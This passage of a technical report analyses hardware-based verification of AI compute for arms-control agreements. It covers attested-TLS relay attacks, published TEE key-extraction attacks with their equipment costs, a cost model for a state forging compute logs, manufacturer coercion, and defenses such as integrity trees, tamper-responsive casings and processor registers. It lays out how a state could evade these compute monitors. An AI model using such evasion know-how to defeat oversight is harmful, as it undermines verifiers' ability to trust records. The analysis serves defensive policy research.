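TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, normally protects against connecting to the wrong computer because a certificate ties the server's key to its name. Attested TLS adds a quote to the connection. Two versions of it, Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard, send the quote in place of the usual certificate. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) analyzed both in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* and found that an attacker can divert a connection to any server anywhere that runs the same software in a TEE.

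Sardar had reported the problem to the internet standards group for TLS in February 2025, using a bank's website as an example. A customer would learn that the computer's software was as expected, but not that the computer belonged to the bank. An attacker could therefore divert the connection to another computer without stealing a key, even if the attestation hardware were perfect. A second attack uses one attestation key stolen from any machine whose certificate is still valid. The attacker diverts the connection to that machine and signs whatever measurement the customer expects. Sardar adds that a hostile operator has no reason to report that its machine is compromised, so the certificate may stay valid.

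Checking the server's name is not enough, because the quote must also belong to the same connection. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, examined seven ways of linking the quote to the connection during setup and found a relay attack on each. When the nonce is the only link, a dishonest server can forward it to an honest server and return that server's quote, again without stealing a key. When the quote contains the honest server's public TLS key, the attacker also needs the matching private key.

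That private key is normally in the virtual machine's memory, so TEE.fail's results on AMD are useful to a state. Reading the TLS key from memory could let the state present one server's genuine attestation report as another's, although it would not let the state sign a report.

According to *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), an industry consortium archived its vulnerable software in July 2026, and the company Privasys changed its design in September. The document still listed a product from Edgeless Systems and a system from Meta as vulnerable in September. Sardar proposes requesting the quote after the connection is open and tying it to a secret that only the two ends share. Sardar knows of no attacks on this method, but a formal proof is unfinished.

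The fix would show that the machine at the other end of the connection produced the quote. It wouldn't show what the servers next to that machine are doing. It also wouldn't show where the machine is, because attestation shows what code is running but not where, as Rezabek and colleagues point out. They also describe a "mix-and-match" attack, in which an operator runs a protected virtual machine on one computer and forwards TPM requests to another. Each answer is genuine, but the operator presents answers from two computers as if they came from one.

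### How many machines one key can speak for

Every Intel and AMD quote comes with an identifier for the processor, which is in the PCK certificate on Intel servers and in the report itself on AMD servers. *TEE Anchor* points out that an attacker with a stolen key is still bound to this identifier, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. Whether a key stolen from one processor can be used to impersonate others therefore depends on whether the verifier checks the identifier.

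Suppose the verifier accepts a quote from any genuine chip. A state that wants false logs for thirteen servers could buy one processor, extract its key in a laboratory, and sign all thirteen logs. Keysight calls this kind of attack "Break Once, Run Everywhere". A verifier cannot tell from a quote whether the key that signed it has leaked. The state could also relay quotes from one honest server as if they came from all thirteen, without stealing a key.

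Even a verifier who only compared identifiers would notice the same processor appearing thirteen times. The state could avoid this by buying thirteen processors and extracting their keys, without touching the servers in its data center.

If the verifier has instead registered the processor in each server, purchased chips are useless. The state has to extract a key from each of the thirteen servers or make each one sign a false measurement.

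Even if the register of processors is accurate, the state could hide what its GPUs are doing. It could move a registered processor into a spare server, run harmless jobs there, and use the original server's GPUs with an unregistered processor. The registered processor's log would accurately record the harmless jobs but omit the GPUs' work. To detect this, the verifier would need to track the GPUs as well, and check that the processor and GPUs are still in their original server.

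A state with legal power over the manufacturer might also avoid extracting keys one at a time. The Ritual engineer argues, while admitting this is speculative, that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root secrets of the processors they ship, and that a secret government order could force them to disclose the signing keys for particular machines. This possibility matters mainly for the manufacturer's home country, since other states would have to steal the same data.

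### What the key does not supply

A state with a key can sign any account of its computing, but it still has to write that account. The earlier example had thirteen servers, with eight GPUs each, in a data center of 1,250 servers. If each of the thirteen logged one job a minute for 100 days, the state would need about 1.9 million false entries.

The easiest way to falsify the record would be to log the servers as idle, but their power use might contradict it. Suppose a server draws 10 kilowatts when busy and 2 when idle. Over 100 days, thirteen busy servers would use about 250,000 kilowatt-hours more than if they were idle. That is less than 1% of the roughly 30 million kilowatt-hours the whole site would use if every server in the building were busy, so the discrepancy might not be noticeable at the site's main meter. A meter on each rack would show servers drawing five times the expected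 power.

The state could solve the power problem by claiming that the servers were busy with permitted work, but it would then need believable jobs. Each entry contains hashes of an input and an output, and the verifier could ask for the data behind any entries it chose. The state cannot find data to fit a hash it made up, so it would need real inputs and outputs from the start. If the verifier could also rerun the jobs on a machine it trusted, the outputs would have to be close to what the approved model produces. Generating them would take roughly as much computing as the log claimed, and the state would have to do that work somewhere else.

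The state could gamble that the verifier would not pick a false entry. If a share f of all entries is false, the chance that a random sample of k entries includes at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If all servers log at the same rate, 13 of 1,250 servers make f about 1.04%. A sample of 300 entries would then include at least one false entry about 96% of the time. However, this check requires the verifier's machine to handle the model and some users' prompts, which hashing was meant to avoid.

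The jobs in a fabricated log should also have left traces elsewhere if they were real. If the log describes answers to outside customers, requests must have arrived over the network, and some of those customers may have their own records. The state could say the work was for a ministry, but that explanation would be weak if the ministry had no need for so many answers. A supplier's invoices might also list more GPUs than the logs account for, or replacement parts for servers that the state reported as barely used.

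Making people's accounts match a fabricated record is harder than making files match it. The Ritual engineer's essay notes that a hardware attack involves a chain of people who know what is happening, from those who obtain the equipment to those who install it. The essay assumes a commercial data center, where guards and other staff might stop or report an attacker. In a state program the guards would cooperate, but the technicians would still know what they had installed, and other staff would know which servers they had repaired and which projects had used them. An inspector could question them separately and compare their answers with the log.

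The state can influence much of this evidence without any cryptography. Its electricity company can misreport meter readings, its telephone company can delete traffic records, and its staff can rehearse their answers. Records that customers and suppliers keep abroad and testimony from people who have left the country are harder to change.

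## What key extraction costs a state

Researchers have stolen attestation keys and forged measurements using parts and instruments that mostly cost less than $1,000. A state would spend far more on engineers to find a working method, and it would have to keep that method secret. If it needed false records for many servers, the total expense would probably still be a small fraction of what the servers cost.

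### Published prices and times

| Attack | Target | Equipment | Time on the machine | What the attacker gains | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM-FAIL (2020) | Intel and STMicroelectronics TPMs | None | Under 2 minutes on Intel's TPM | Signing key | Yes |
| EUCLEAK (2024) | Infineon security chips | About €10,000 | A few minutes, plus later computation | Signing key | Only in newer versions |
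| Voltage glitch (2021) | AMD EPYC, Zen 1 to Zen 3 | About $42 | 13.5 to 46.5 minutes on average, after hours of setup | Attestation secrets | No |
| faulTPM (2023) | AMD firmware TPM | Under $200 | 2 to 3 hours | Everything the TPM stores | No change to the chips |
| BadFuse (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | None | About 21 hours for the bit-by-bit method | Root seed for all attestation keys | No |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Up to 45 minutes | SGX attestation key | Not for the encryption |
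| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, DDR5 | Under $1,000 | 3 or 15 minutes | Intel's PCK | Not for the encryption |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Under €50 | No figure | Provisioning key on SGX; false measurement on SEV-SNP | No |
| TPM Genie (2018) | Separate TPM | Under $50 | Seconds to fit on some machines | False measurement | None that stops the owner |
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | About $10 | One visit | False measurement | Yes |
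| DDRop (2026) | Intel TDX, DDR5 | $159 | Minutes to install | False measurement | Intel's stronger mode does not stop it |
| Mior (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | A device such as a graphics card | No visit needed | False measurement | Yes |
| Membuster (2020) | Early Intel SGX | $170,000, or from $6,500 a month | A few seconds of recording | Data only | No |
| Skyfall (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | None | No visit needed | Data only | Yes |

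Schneier gives a time of three minutes for TEE.fail, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives about 15 minutes.

No public source measures what any of these attacks would cost a state. A state could buy the same parts at the same prices, so each equipment figure is an upper bound on what it would need to spend on equipment for that attack. The figures put no limit on the cost of labor, or on the cost of attacking a chip that nobody has publicly broken.

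### What the prices leave out

De Meulemeester and colleagues itemize the $159 for DDRop as $75 for the board that goes under the memory module, including its components, $44 for the control board, and $40 for a small microcontroller. The total excludes research and assembly. Nine people at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google did the work. If each had spent half their time on it for a year, that would be 4.5 years of labor. At an assumed $300,000 per person per year, including overheads, the labor would cost $1.35 million, or about 8,500 times as much as the parts.

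Much of the work goes into finding out how the target behaves. Shen and Qin, who used software to extract AMD's root seed, began with a 2021 AMD bulletin that acknowledged a flaw without explaining it. They write in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that most such bulletins lack the details an attacker needs, so they had to reverse-engineer the firmware to find the cause. They then mapped fuses that AMD had not documented and discovered that burning the same fuse twice does no damage. Burning a fuse is permanent, so a wrong guess can ruin a processor.

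Failed attempts also take time. Glitching on AMD's Zen 3 processor ran for nearly 18 days, and Tarnovsky spent six months on one Infineon chip.

Once researchers publish a method, the next attacker can skip much of this work. Besides the DDRop designs, it can use Buhren and Krachenfels's released code for controlling their glitches and deriving AMD's keys, and Shen and Qin's source code for their whole attack. A state that reuses published work saves money but gives the verifier a known attack to look for. To get a method that nobody else knows, it has to pay for its own research.

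AI probably reduces the cost of that research, since much of reverse engineering is reading machine code and working out what it does. But the public evidence from 2026 does not show by how much. Shen and Qin's paper, the year's most detailed example of such work on a security processor, does not state the hours spent or compare AI-assisted with unaided analysis.

### A simple cost model

A state pays for research once and then pays again for each key:

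total = F + N × c

F is the fixed cost of research, N is the number of keys, and c is the cost of extracting each one.

Suppose a verifier has registered 2,000 servers and the state wants a key from every one. If a technician needs an hour per server, the work takes 2,000 hours, or one working year of 50 40-hour weeks. An hour is longer than the published times for WireTap and TEE.fail, so it leaves time to open the server and put it back. If the technician costs $300,000 a year, each key costs $150 and all 2,000 cost $300,000.

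The other two inputs, the research budget and the price of a server, are less certain. The assumed budget is $10 million, enough for 15 specialists for two years plus $1 million for instruments and test machines. It is more than seven times the rough estimate for DDRop because it allows for dead ends and for a laboratory that works in secret. A server with eight GPUs is assumed to cost $300,000, which is probably low for current models. At that price, the cluster costs $600 million.

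With these assumptions, extracting a single key costs $10,000,150, almost all of it for research. Extracting 2,000 keys costs $10.3 million, or $5,150 each. The total is 1.7% of the price of the cluster.

| Assumption | Fixed research | Cost per key | Total for one key | Total for 2,000 keys | Share of cluster price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $10 million | $150 | $10.0 million | $10.3 million | 1.7% |
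| The state adapts a published attack | $1 million | $150 | $1.0 million | $1.3 million | 0.2% |
| Updates force three more extractions a year | $10 million | $600 | $10.0 million | $11.2 million | 1.9% |
| The chip resists all known attacks | $100 million | $150 | $100.0 million | $100.3 million | 16.7% |
| Technicians must open each chip | $10 million | $50,000 | $10.1 million | $110 million | 18.3% |

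All of these inputs are assumptions, but the result for 2,000 servers does not depend on their being exact. Extraction would cost as much as the cluster if each key cost about $295,000 with the research budget at $10 million, or if the research cost nearly $600 million with the cost per key at $150. XCA classes Mior as an attack that runs entirely in software. Such an attack could bring the cost per server below $150, because one administrator can run it on many machines.

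A state that needs only a few false records may find it cheaper to buy extra servers and hide them. The thirteen servers in the earlier example would cost $3.9 million, fit in a few racks and draw about 130 kilowatts. If the state can get the chips and hide the building, this is cheaper than a $10 million research program. Each forged record saves the state from buying a $300,000 server, so forging becomes cheaper at 34 servers. If AI or a published attack cut the research cost to $1 million, forging would be cheaper from the fourth server on.

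Strict controls on chip sales would also make forging more attractive, since a state that cannot buy undeclared GPUs has to misuse the ones it has declared.

Damage to chips could matter more than money. If one extraction in ten ruined the processor, the state would lose 200 of its 2,000 registered processors. It could buy replacements, but it would have to register them and explain 200 failures to the verifier. Thirteen extractions at the same rate would probably ruin one or two processors, which could easily pass as ordinary breakdowns.

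The model also assumes that research eventually succeeds. A laboratory might spend $100 million attacking a well-designed chip without extracting a key, and it would have to start again if the verifier required a new generation of hardware. Published attacks don't show how likely such a failure is, because researchers seldom publish failed attempts.

### What states can do that universities usually cannot

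Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts the adversaries of such hardware into three tiers:

1. **Commercial companies** want to avoid license fees or reporting rules. They mostly attack software, for example by altering poorly protected firmware or disguising one kind of work as another.
2. **Well-funded non-state groups** work in countries that tolerate them. They can glitch chips or measure their power use and radiation, but only on selected machines.
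3. **States** have laboratories that can open a chip, edit its circuits and read signals from inside it.

Attacks on memory traffic do not fit neatly into these tiers. Chuang and colleagues found that hobbyists could afford to attack the memory bus. A state can use the same cheap method on its servers and reserve its expensive laboratories for chips that resist the method.

Those laboratories use instruments that chip makers developed to find manufacturing defects. Manufacturers usually mount a server processor with its wiring facing the circuit board, which leaves the back of the silicon on top, under the cooler. Infrared light passes through silicon, so analysts can aim an infrared laser at a transistor from behind. The reflected light varies slightly with the voltage, which lets them follow a signal without touching a wire. They can also use a focused ion beam to cut a wire that would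 trigger an alarm, or to add a connection that brings a buried signal to the surface.

Some universities have access to these instruments. In 2017, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin used laser probing to read protected data from a commercial programmable chip. The chip's smallest features measured 28 nanometers, much finer than the laser could resolve, but the team estimated that an attacker would need fewer than ten working days. Manufacturers have begun to respond, and Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is building protection for the back of the chip into the silicon.

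Newer processors are harder to edit with an ion beam. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, notes that chips made with processes below 7 nanometers have features smaller than most common ion-beam tools can resolve. Petrie proposes scattering thousands of small security circuits across each AI chip, so that an attacker would have to disable most of them to use the chip without permission. An attestation key lacks this protection, because an attacker needs to read only one secret from each chip.

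Ansari argues that opening and probing thousands of chips individually is economically implausible even for a state. The model partly supports this. The $50,000 per key in its last row consists of $12,000 for two weeks of a specialist's time and $38,000 for instruments and spoiled chips. For 2,000 servers, the total is less than a fifth of the cluster's price, but the work would take 80 years of specialist labor. Few governments could assign enough suitable people to it. Thirteen chips would take about half a year of one specialist's time, so the labor required does not prevent a small deception.

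States can also intercept equipment in transit. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published by Glenn Greenwald in 2014 describe US National Security Agency (NSA) staff opening shipments of network equipment, installing surveillance devices, and sending the packages on to their buyers. An inspected state could intercept the verifier's equipment, such as a computer brought in to rerun logged jobs, though it has no need to intercept its own servers.

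Shen and Qin warn that somebody in the supply chain could use the first step of their attack to hide code in the firmware of an EPYC Milan server, which would then start normally. A verifier who knew of the risk could reinstall official firmware before trusting the machine. That would not remove a circuit board hidden under a memory module, and De Meulemeester and colleagues list tampering during shipment as one way an attacker might install such a board.

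### When the manufacturer cooperates

All these methods are for a state that has to get past the manufacturer's protections. Asad and colleagues state that the security model of SEV-SNP requires trust in AMD, and Intel's and NVIDIA's attestation also requires trust in the manufacturer. A state that can compel the manufacturer may be able to get the keys without touching a server.

AMD's certificate service suggests that the company keeps the necessary secrets. Each Milan processor has 256³, or about 16.8 million, possible combinations of version numbers for three components. AMD's server certifies the key for any combination a verifier requests, including those with firmware that AMD wrote years after it made the chip. To certify a key, AMD has to know its public half, which it can calculate only from the chip's secret. AMD could have prepared a list of public keys at the factory for the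 versions it expected to release, but keeping the secret would be much simpler. According to Sharemind, Intel keeps its processors' root secrets.

A manufacturer compelled by a state could hand over the secrets for listed processors. The state could then sign with the chips' real keys, and a verifier would see nothing unusual. The manufacturer could instead certify a new key for an existing chip, but a verifier who had kept the old certificate could notice two different keys for the same chip and firmware version. The manufacturer could also sign special firmware that reports whatever measurement the state wants. The chip would accept that firmware as genuine, though an inspector might find it by comparing the files on the server with the public release.

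Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments, is a close historical parallel. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported in February 2020 that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 for about $5.75 million. Crypto AG sold machines to more than 120 countries, and the agencies had it weaken many of the machines so they could read customers' messages. The machines were genuine Crypto AG products, so checking their origin would not have revealed the problem.

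An agency can also steal from a manufacturer it does not control. In February 2015, citing documents Snowden had leaked, The Intercept reported that American and British agents had broken into the network of Gemalto, a Dutch maker of SIM cards. According to the report, they collected the cards' secret keys as Gemalto sent them to telephone companies. Gemalto replied that an intrusion had probably taken place in 2010 and 2011 but could not have led to a massive theft of keys. Each SIM card has its own key, as each server processor does, so stealing keys from individual devices is slow. Separate keys give no protection, however, if a thief can copy the manufacturer's list.

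It is less clear whether US law would let the government secretly demand a chip maker's keys, as the Ritual engineer speculates. The engineer has in mind national security letters, which the government uses to demand records, usually forbidding the recipient from disclosing the demand. It issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. However, the law limits these letters to certain kinds of customer records, so a demand for a processor's secrets would probably need a court order or another legal power. In 2013, a US court ordered Lavabit, an email provider that Snowden had used, to hand over the private key protecting all its customers' connections. Its owner complied under threat of fines and closed the service.

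Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are headquartered in the United States, where the government could compel them to hand over keys, so physical attacks matter less to the US than to China. If the US were the inspected state, its main obstacles might be legal and political, and obtaining thousands of keys would take little more effort than obtaining one. China would need its own laboratory program or a theft like the one reported at Gemalto. The positions would reverse for servers with Chinese processors, because the Chinese government could compel their makers.

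Countries that manufacture the chips have a different kind of access. Ansari considers a hidden backdoor, added during design, manufacturing or packaging, more serious than attacks on individual chips because it would affect an entire production run. Petrie proposes auditing the design and taking apart a random sample of finished chips to look for changes. That could expose an altered circuit, but not a copied list of keys, because copying keys doesn't change the chips.

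### The cost of secrecy

The more people know about a forgery, the more likely one of them is to reveal it. Suppose each person has the same probability q of exposing the secret in a year, independently of the others. If m people know it for t years, the chance of exposure is

1 − (1 − q)ᵐᵗ

If twenty people keep a secret for five years, mt is 100. The chance of exposure is then 63% if q is 1%, and about 10% if q is 0.1%. Nobody knows the right value of q for a program like this, and real leaks are not independent. Still, the calculation shows why a small difference in loyalty or discipline could matter more to a state than the price of its equipment.

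Quick extraction helps the state involve fewer people. One technician could take keys from 2,000 servers in a year. Ten could finish in five weeks, but ten people would then know the secret for as long as it mattered. Updates can force the state to work faster. If a verifier gave the state 60 days to install an update, and the state needed a new key from every server in that time, it would need at least six full-time technicians. A state that needed keys from only thirteen servers could still rely on one.

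A state that has the manufacturer's help does not need technicians, but company lawyers, engineers and executives may learn of the request. They may have less reason than intelligence officers to keep quiet, and their company has more to lose. The Ritual engineer's essay quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer, who argued that "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business". Glaze was writing about cloud companies, but foreign buyers would have at least as much reason to abandon a chip maker that had helped forge records.

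Past secrets of this kind have lasted for very different lengths of time. The CIA kept its stake in Crypto AG until 2018, nearly half a century after buying it, but suspicion arose much earlier. Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of the company's salesmen, in 1992 and held him for about nine months, although he apparently knew nothing of the agencies' role. Iraq's concealment of its weapons programs failed sooner. After Hussein Kamel, who had run the programs, defected in August 1995, Iraq gave inspectors many documents and admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents.

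The penalty for being caught could easily exceed the cost of the attack. If the state stood to lose the $600 million cluster, a 10% chance of exposure would mean an expected loss of $60 million, almost six times the cost of extracting all 2,000 keys. Sanctions, an end to chip imports, or a rival's decision to leave the agreement could bring much larger losses. These losses deter a state only if it expects other governments to believe the evidence and act on it.

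A state accused of signing false records with a stolen key could also claim that a foreign intelligence service had extracted the key and forged the records to frame it. Anyone who holds the key can produce the same signatures, so this claim would be hard to disprove from the signatures alone. The state would find it much harder to explain away an interposer found inside a guarded server, or a technician who could describe installing it.

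## Protections in chips, enclosures and data centers

Better hardware could stop some of these attacks before an inspector has to look for them. Early SGX encrypted memory in a way that would have defeated WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop, but Intel gave that up to make its servers faster. Banks have long kept keys in casings that erase them when somebody cuts through the wall, but such casings work best when the owner wants tampering to be detected.

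### Memory encryption with counters

*A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) explains how early SGX's counter tree detects old data, using a small tree that covers four blocks. Suppose the blocks' counters in memory are 3, 5, 2 and 9, and the processor holds its own number, 7. Memory also holds a check value for each block, calculated from the block's data and counter, and another check value calculated from all four counters and the 7.

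The processor now writes new data to the first block. It raises that block's counter to 4 and its own number to 8, then recalculates both check values. An attacker who recorded everything beforehand can put back the old data, counter and check values, which are consistent with one another. But the processor calculates the second check value from 3, 5, 2, 9 and the 8 it now holds, and the result doesn't match the one in memory. To succeed, the attacker would have to change the 8, which never leaves the chip.

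If a check value doesn't match, the processor stops using its memory until somebody restarts the machine, which creates new keys. A blind guess at a 56-bit check value has a 1 in 2⁵⁶ chance of being right. Gueron estimates that 2⁵⁶ tries would take about two million years at one try per millisecond.

Gueron warned that without replay protection, an attacker could swap in recorded pieces of a forged enclave while the processor still reported the genuine enclave's identity. BadRAM and DDRop later produced false measurements in a similar way on designs without an integrity tree.

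The tree takes up a lot of memory. In Gueron's layout, each 64-byte block needs 8 bytes for its counter and 8 for its check value, which adds 25%, and the levels above add nearly 2% more. A terabyte of protected data would need about 270 gigabytes of counters and check values. Reading one block can require fetching six blocks from memory, and the five extra levels needed for a terabyte would raise that to eleven.

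A cache of recently used counters avoids most of these fetches. When Gueron ran a Go-playing program on ten inputs, the encryption engine slowed it by 2.2% to 14%, averaging 5.5%. The program fitted into protected memory, so these figures exclude the time spent moving data in and out of a small protected area. *Fault Attacks on Encrypted General Purpose Compute Platforms* (2016) cites a 2007 tree by Rogers and colleagues that cut the slowdown from 12.1% to 1.8% but still needed 21.5% more storage.

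A verifier might not need the tree to cover a whole terabyte. Intel's signing enclaves and a small logging program could probably fit in the 96 MB that Gueron's layout offered, and ordinary encryption could cover everything else. Johnson and colleagues note that SGX's interface can support more than one kind of memory protection, but the server design they describe uses only the weaker kind.

Another approach is to protect the wires between chips. Johnson and colleagues describe how Intel's servers use counters on the link between two processors, where each end can keep track of the messages. Ordinary memory modules do not track messages this way. *SecDDR* (2022) proposes memory chips that check an encrypted code before they carry out a write, so that an attacker cannot redirect the write undetected. Memory makers would have to build new chips, and a state could then attack the keys in them.

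Replay protection continues to appear in new products. According to the hardware news site ServeTheHome, AMD's presentation at the 2026 Hot Chips conference listed encryption with rolling counters for its Versal Premium Gen 2, a chip whose circuits customers can configure. AMD's server processors still lack replay protection.

The tree protects only data outside the processor. Foreshadow, SGAxe and Plundervolt all succeeded against SGX processors that had the tree, because they attacked data or calculations inside the chip. Membuster also succeeded by reading addresses, which Gueron had said the design would not hide.

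Intel's cryptographic integrity mode for TDX has much less overhead than an integrity tree. It stores a 28-bit check value in the extra bits that server memory has for correcting errors, so it uses no ordinary memory and needs no extra fetches, but the memory can correct fewer errors. The mode is not a substitute for the tree, because DDRop forged a measurement with the mode switched on.

### AMD's tamper-resistant chips

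On 12 November 2026, AMD announced chips with built-in protection against attacks through the back of the silicon, the side used for laser probing. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* reproduces the announcement. A second piece of silicon with sensors covers the entire back of the main one, and the chip will not start if somebody damages or removes this cover. AMD also added a second type of glitch detector to help catch disturbances that hit two power supplies at once.

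AMD's announcement covers three models of configurable chips for embedded systems, all in the Versal AI Edge Series Gen 2 range. It does not cover server processors. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) lists the intended customers as defense, critical infrastructure, data center networking and financial technology. AMD expects to ship samples in the second half of 2027 and start production in the first half of 2028, so outside researchers have had no chance to attack the chips.

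AMD published two bulletins in 2026 about optical attacks on the same generation of its older configurable chips. *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026) acknowledges that an attacker could use light to recover the decrypted contents of an encrypted configuration file. *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* (2026), published in September, describes another attack. AMD called both attacks outside its threat model. The second bulletin advised customers at higher risk to consider tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures.

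If AMD added the new protection to its EPYC server processors, laser probing and voltage glitching would be harder. The protection would not stop BadFuse, which uses only software, or attacks that use boards attached to the memory wires.

### Casings that erase their keys

FIPS 140, the US government's standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys, has four security levels. At Level 2, a device must show signs of tampering if somebody has tampered with it. At Level 3, it must erase its keys when somebody opens a cover. At Level 4, it must detect an attempt to get in from any direction and protect itself against abnormal voltages and temperatures.

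A typical high-security module has a mesh of fine wires around its circuit board. A battery-powered circuit monitors the mesh and erases the keys if a drill breaks a wire or connects two of them. The module also has temperature sensors, because very cold memory chips can hold their contents for a while after losing power, which would give a thief time to read them.

IBM's 4758, a security module that banks used, was the first device certified at the top level. In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge extracted keys from one without touching the casing. They exploited a flaw in the software that banks ran on it, which required about 20 minutes of access, and then used a $995 circuit board to search for the key for about two days. An inspected state would control the software that communicates with any such module, so it could look for the same kind of flaw.

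Some casings don't need a battery because the device derives its key from the casing's physical properties. Vincent Immler and colleagues, working in Germany, developed a flexible cover with a mesh of electrodes. Small differences in manufacturing give each cover its own pattern of electrical capacitance. When the device starts, it measures the pattern, calculates a key from it, and uses the key to decrypt its stored data. Drilling through the cover changes the pattern, so the device can no longer calculate the right key. An attacker can't steal the key while the power is off because it isn't stored. The team made 115 covers and aimed for protection comparable to FIPS 140's Level 3.

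Once the device is running, though, the key is in its circuits like any other key. A state could try to read it from the device's radiation or timing, or through software, without damaging the cover.

### How tamper sensors have failed

Tamper sensors protect only the parts they cover. In 2008, Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson of Cambridge examined two payment terminal models used in British shops, both of which had passed security evaluations. Meshes and switches surrounded the processors, but the line carrying data from the customer's card ran partly outside that protection. The researchers tapped it with a bent paperclip in one model and a needle in the other without triggering an alarm. A server's memory wires are similarly exposed.

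An alarm also needs power and time to act. Chypnosis, a 2025 attack by Tajik and colleagues, lowers a chip's voltage so quickly that its circuits freeze before the alarm can erase anything. The voltage stays just high enough for the chip to keep its stored values, which the attacker can then read with a laser. The team got past voltage and clock sensors on several configurable chips.

*CVE-2025-54520* (2025), the public vulnerability record for Chypnosis, rates the flaw as high severity and names two older AMD chip families as affected. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* lists Versal chips among the products the company was still investigating. The new tamper-resistant chips are Versal chips, and AMD's announcement of their improved glitch detection doesn't mention Chypnosis.

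### An AI chip and its monitor in one casing

The most ambitious proposal, called flexHEG, would put these protections around the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which each casing would hold an AI chip, all its memory, and a second processor. This "guarantee processor" would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, monitor all data going in and out, and sign statements about the chip's work. For example, it could certify, without revealing the model, that a training run stayed below a certain number of operations.

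If somebody tampered with the casing, a separate alarm circuit would erase the signing key and could also blow fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

This would close several of the gaps described earlier. The state would have to get through the casing before it could attach an interposer to the memory. It also could not use another computer's GPU attestation, because the monitor would be connected to the chip it reported on. But power would still have to enter from outside, so the designers would need to isolate the protected chips from the kind of voltage changes that Chypnosis uses.

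Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a tamper-evident casing sufficient for checking what a state has already done, as long as the state could not tamper with many devices unnoticed. To guarantee what a state will do, they call for a casing that disables the chip when someone tampers with it, since a state that had decided to break the agreement openly wouldn't mind leaving evidence. The standard for checking past actions may be too weak for the thirteen servers in the earlier example, which an inspector could easily miss.

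Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a cost increase of 1% to 2% would be acceptable in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with support from the top. These are limits on what buyers might accept, not estimates of flexHEG's cost. For the $600 million cluster in the earlier model, 5% is $30 million, about three times what the state would spend on extracting every key in the base case. The casing could still be worth the money if it forced the state to open each chip, which in the same model raised the state's cost to $110 million and required 80 years of specialist labor.

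If false alarms in the casings disabled one chip in 1,000 each year, the cluster would lose 16 of its 16,000 GPUs annually, worth about $600,000 at the model's prices. The state could also blame a false alarm for any chip it had ruined while trying to break in. The casing also has to let out the heat of a powerful AI chip, which is harder than cooling a bank's security module.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with a built-in monitor would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the others in frontier AI, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. A casing for existing chips would be faster, but it might be easier for the state to separate the monitor from the chip. They suggest replacing the card that connects each AI chip to the network, since data already passes through it. The new card could perhaps use one of AMD's tamper-resistant chips, whose markets include data center networking.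 But AMD's production date is 2028, too late for Petrie and Aarne's goal of large-scale deployment by 2027.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. By their standard, the casing would have to resist highly motivated states.

### Registers of processors and proofs of location

Verifiers can use a register of approved processors with today's servers. *TEE Anchor*, published in September 2026, builds one from ordinary certificates. The organization that runs the machines reads each processor's identifier from a report or certificate that can be traced to the manufacturer, then signs a certificate for that identifier. A verifier checks each quote as usual and also compares the processor's identifier with the one in the organization's certificate. In tests on Intel servers, this added about 5 milliseconds.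 If a machine is compromised or sold, the organization can revoke its certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD.

Intel has a similar system called Platform Ownership Endorsements. AMD offers cloud companies a key, the VLEK, which signs reports in place of the VCEK and shows which company runs the machine.

These systems assume that the organization running the data center is honest, but in an AI agreement that organization would be the inspected state. *TEE Anchor* is meant to stop an outsider from passing off a machine in a garage as one in a guarded data center. It does not cover attackers who can physically reach the organization's own machines.

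A verifier could run the register itself, issuing certificates only for processors its inspectors had seen. This would make purchased chips useless to the state, but the state could still use keys copied from the registered processors.

A register of identifiers doesn't show where the processors are. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organizations, links each processor to a location in a shared register, and its members vote on additions. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the alliance has put only the simplest level of its plan into operation, with human witnesses confirming that a provider controls particular hardware, and checking every processor this way doesn't scale. An arms-control agency could still do it, since one witness spending ten minutes per server could check 10,000 servers in about 42 working weeks. The harder problem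 is that the state could move a processor after the witness left.

More advanced plans link a server's quote to a TPM that the data center has certified. *TEE Anchor* cites a measured delay of about 550 milliseconds for a quote from a separate TPM. The link is weak against a state that owns the building, because the state can reset the TPM or control its bus.

Petrie and colleagues suggest confirming a chip's approximate location by measuring its distance from trusted landmarks, for example by timing its replies. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a computer that answers within one millisecond can be at most 100 kilometers away. This works against smuggling if only the chip has its key. If the state has copied the key, the test locates whichever computer is using the copy, and the state can put that computer next to the landmark.

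### Whose guards they are

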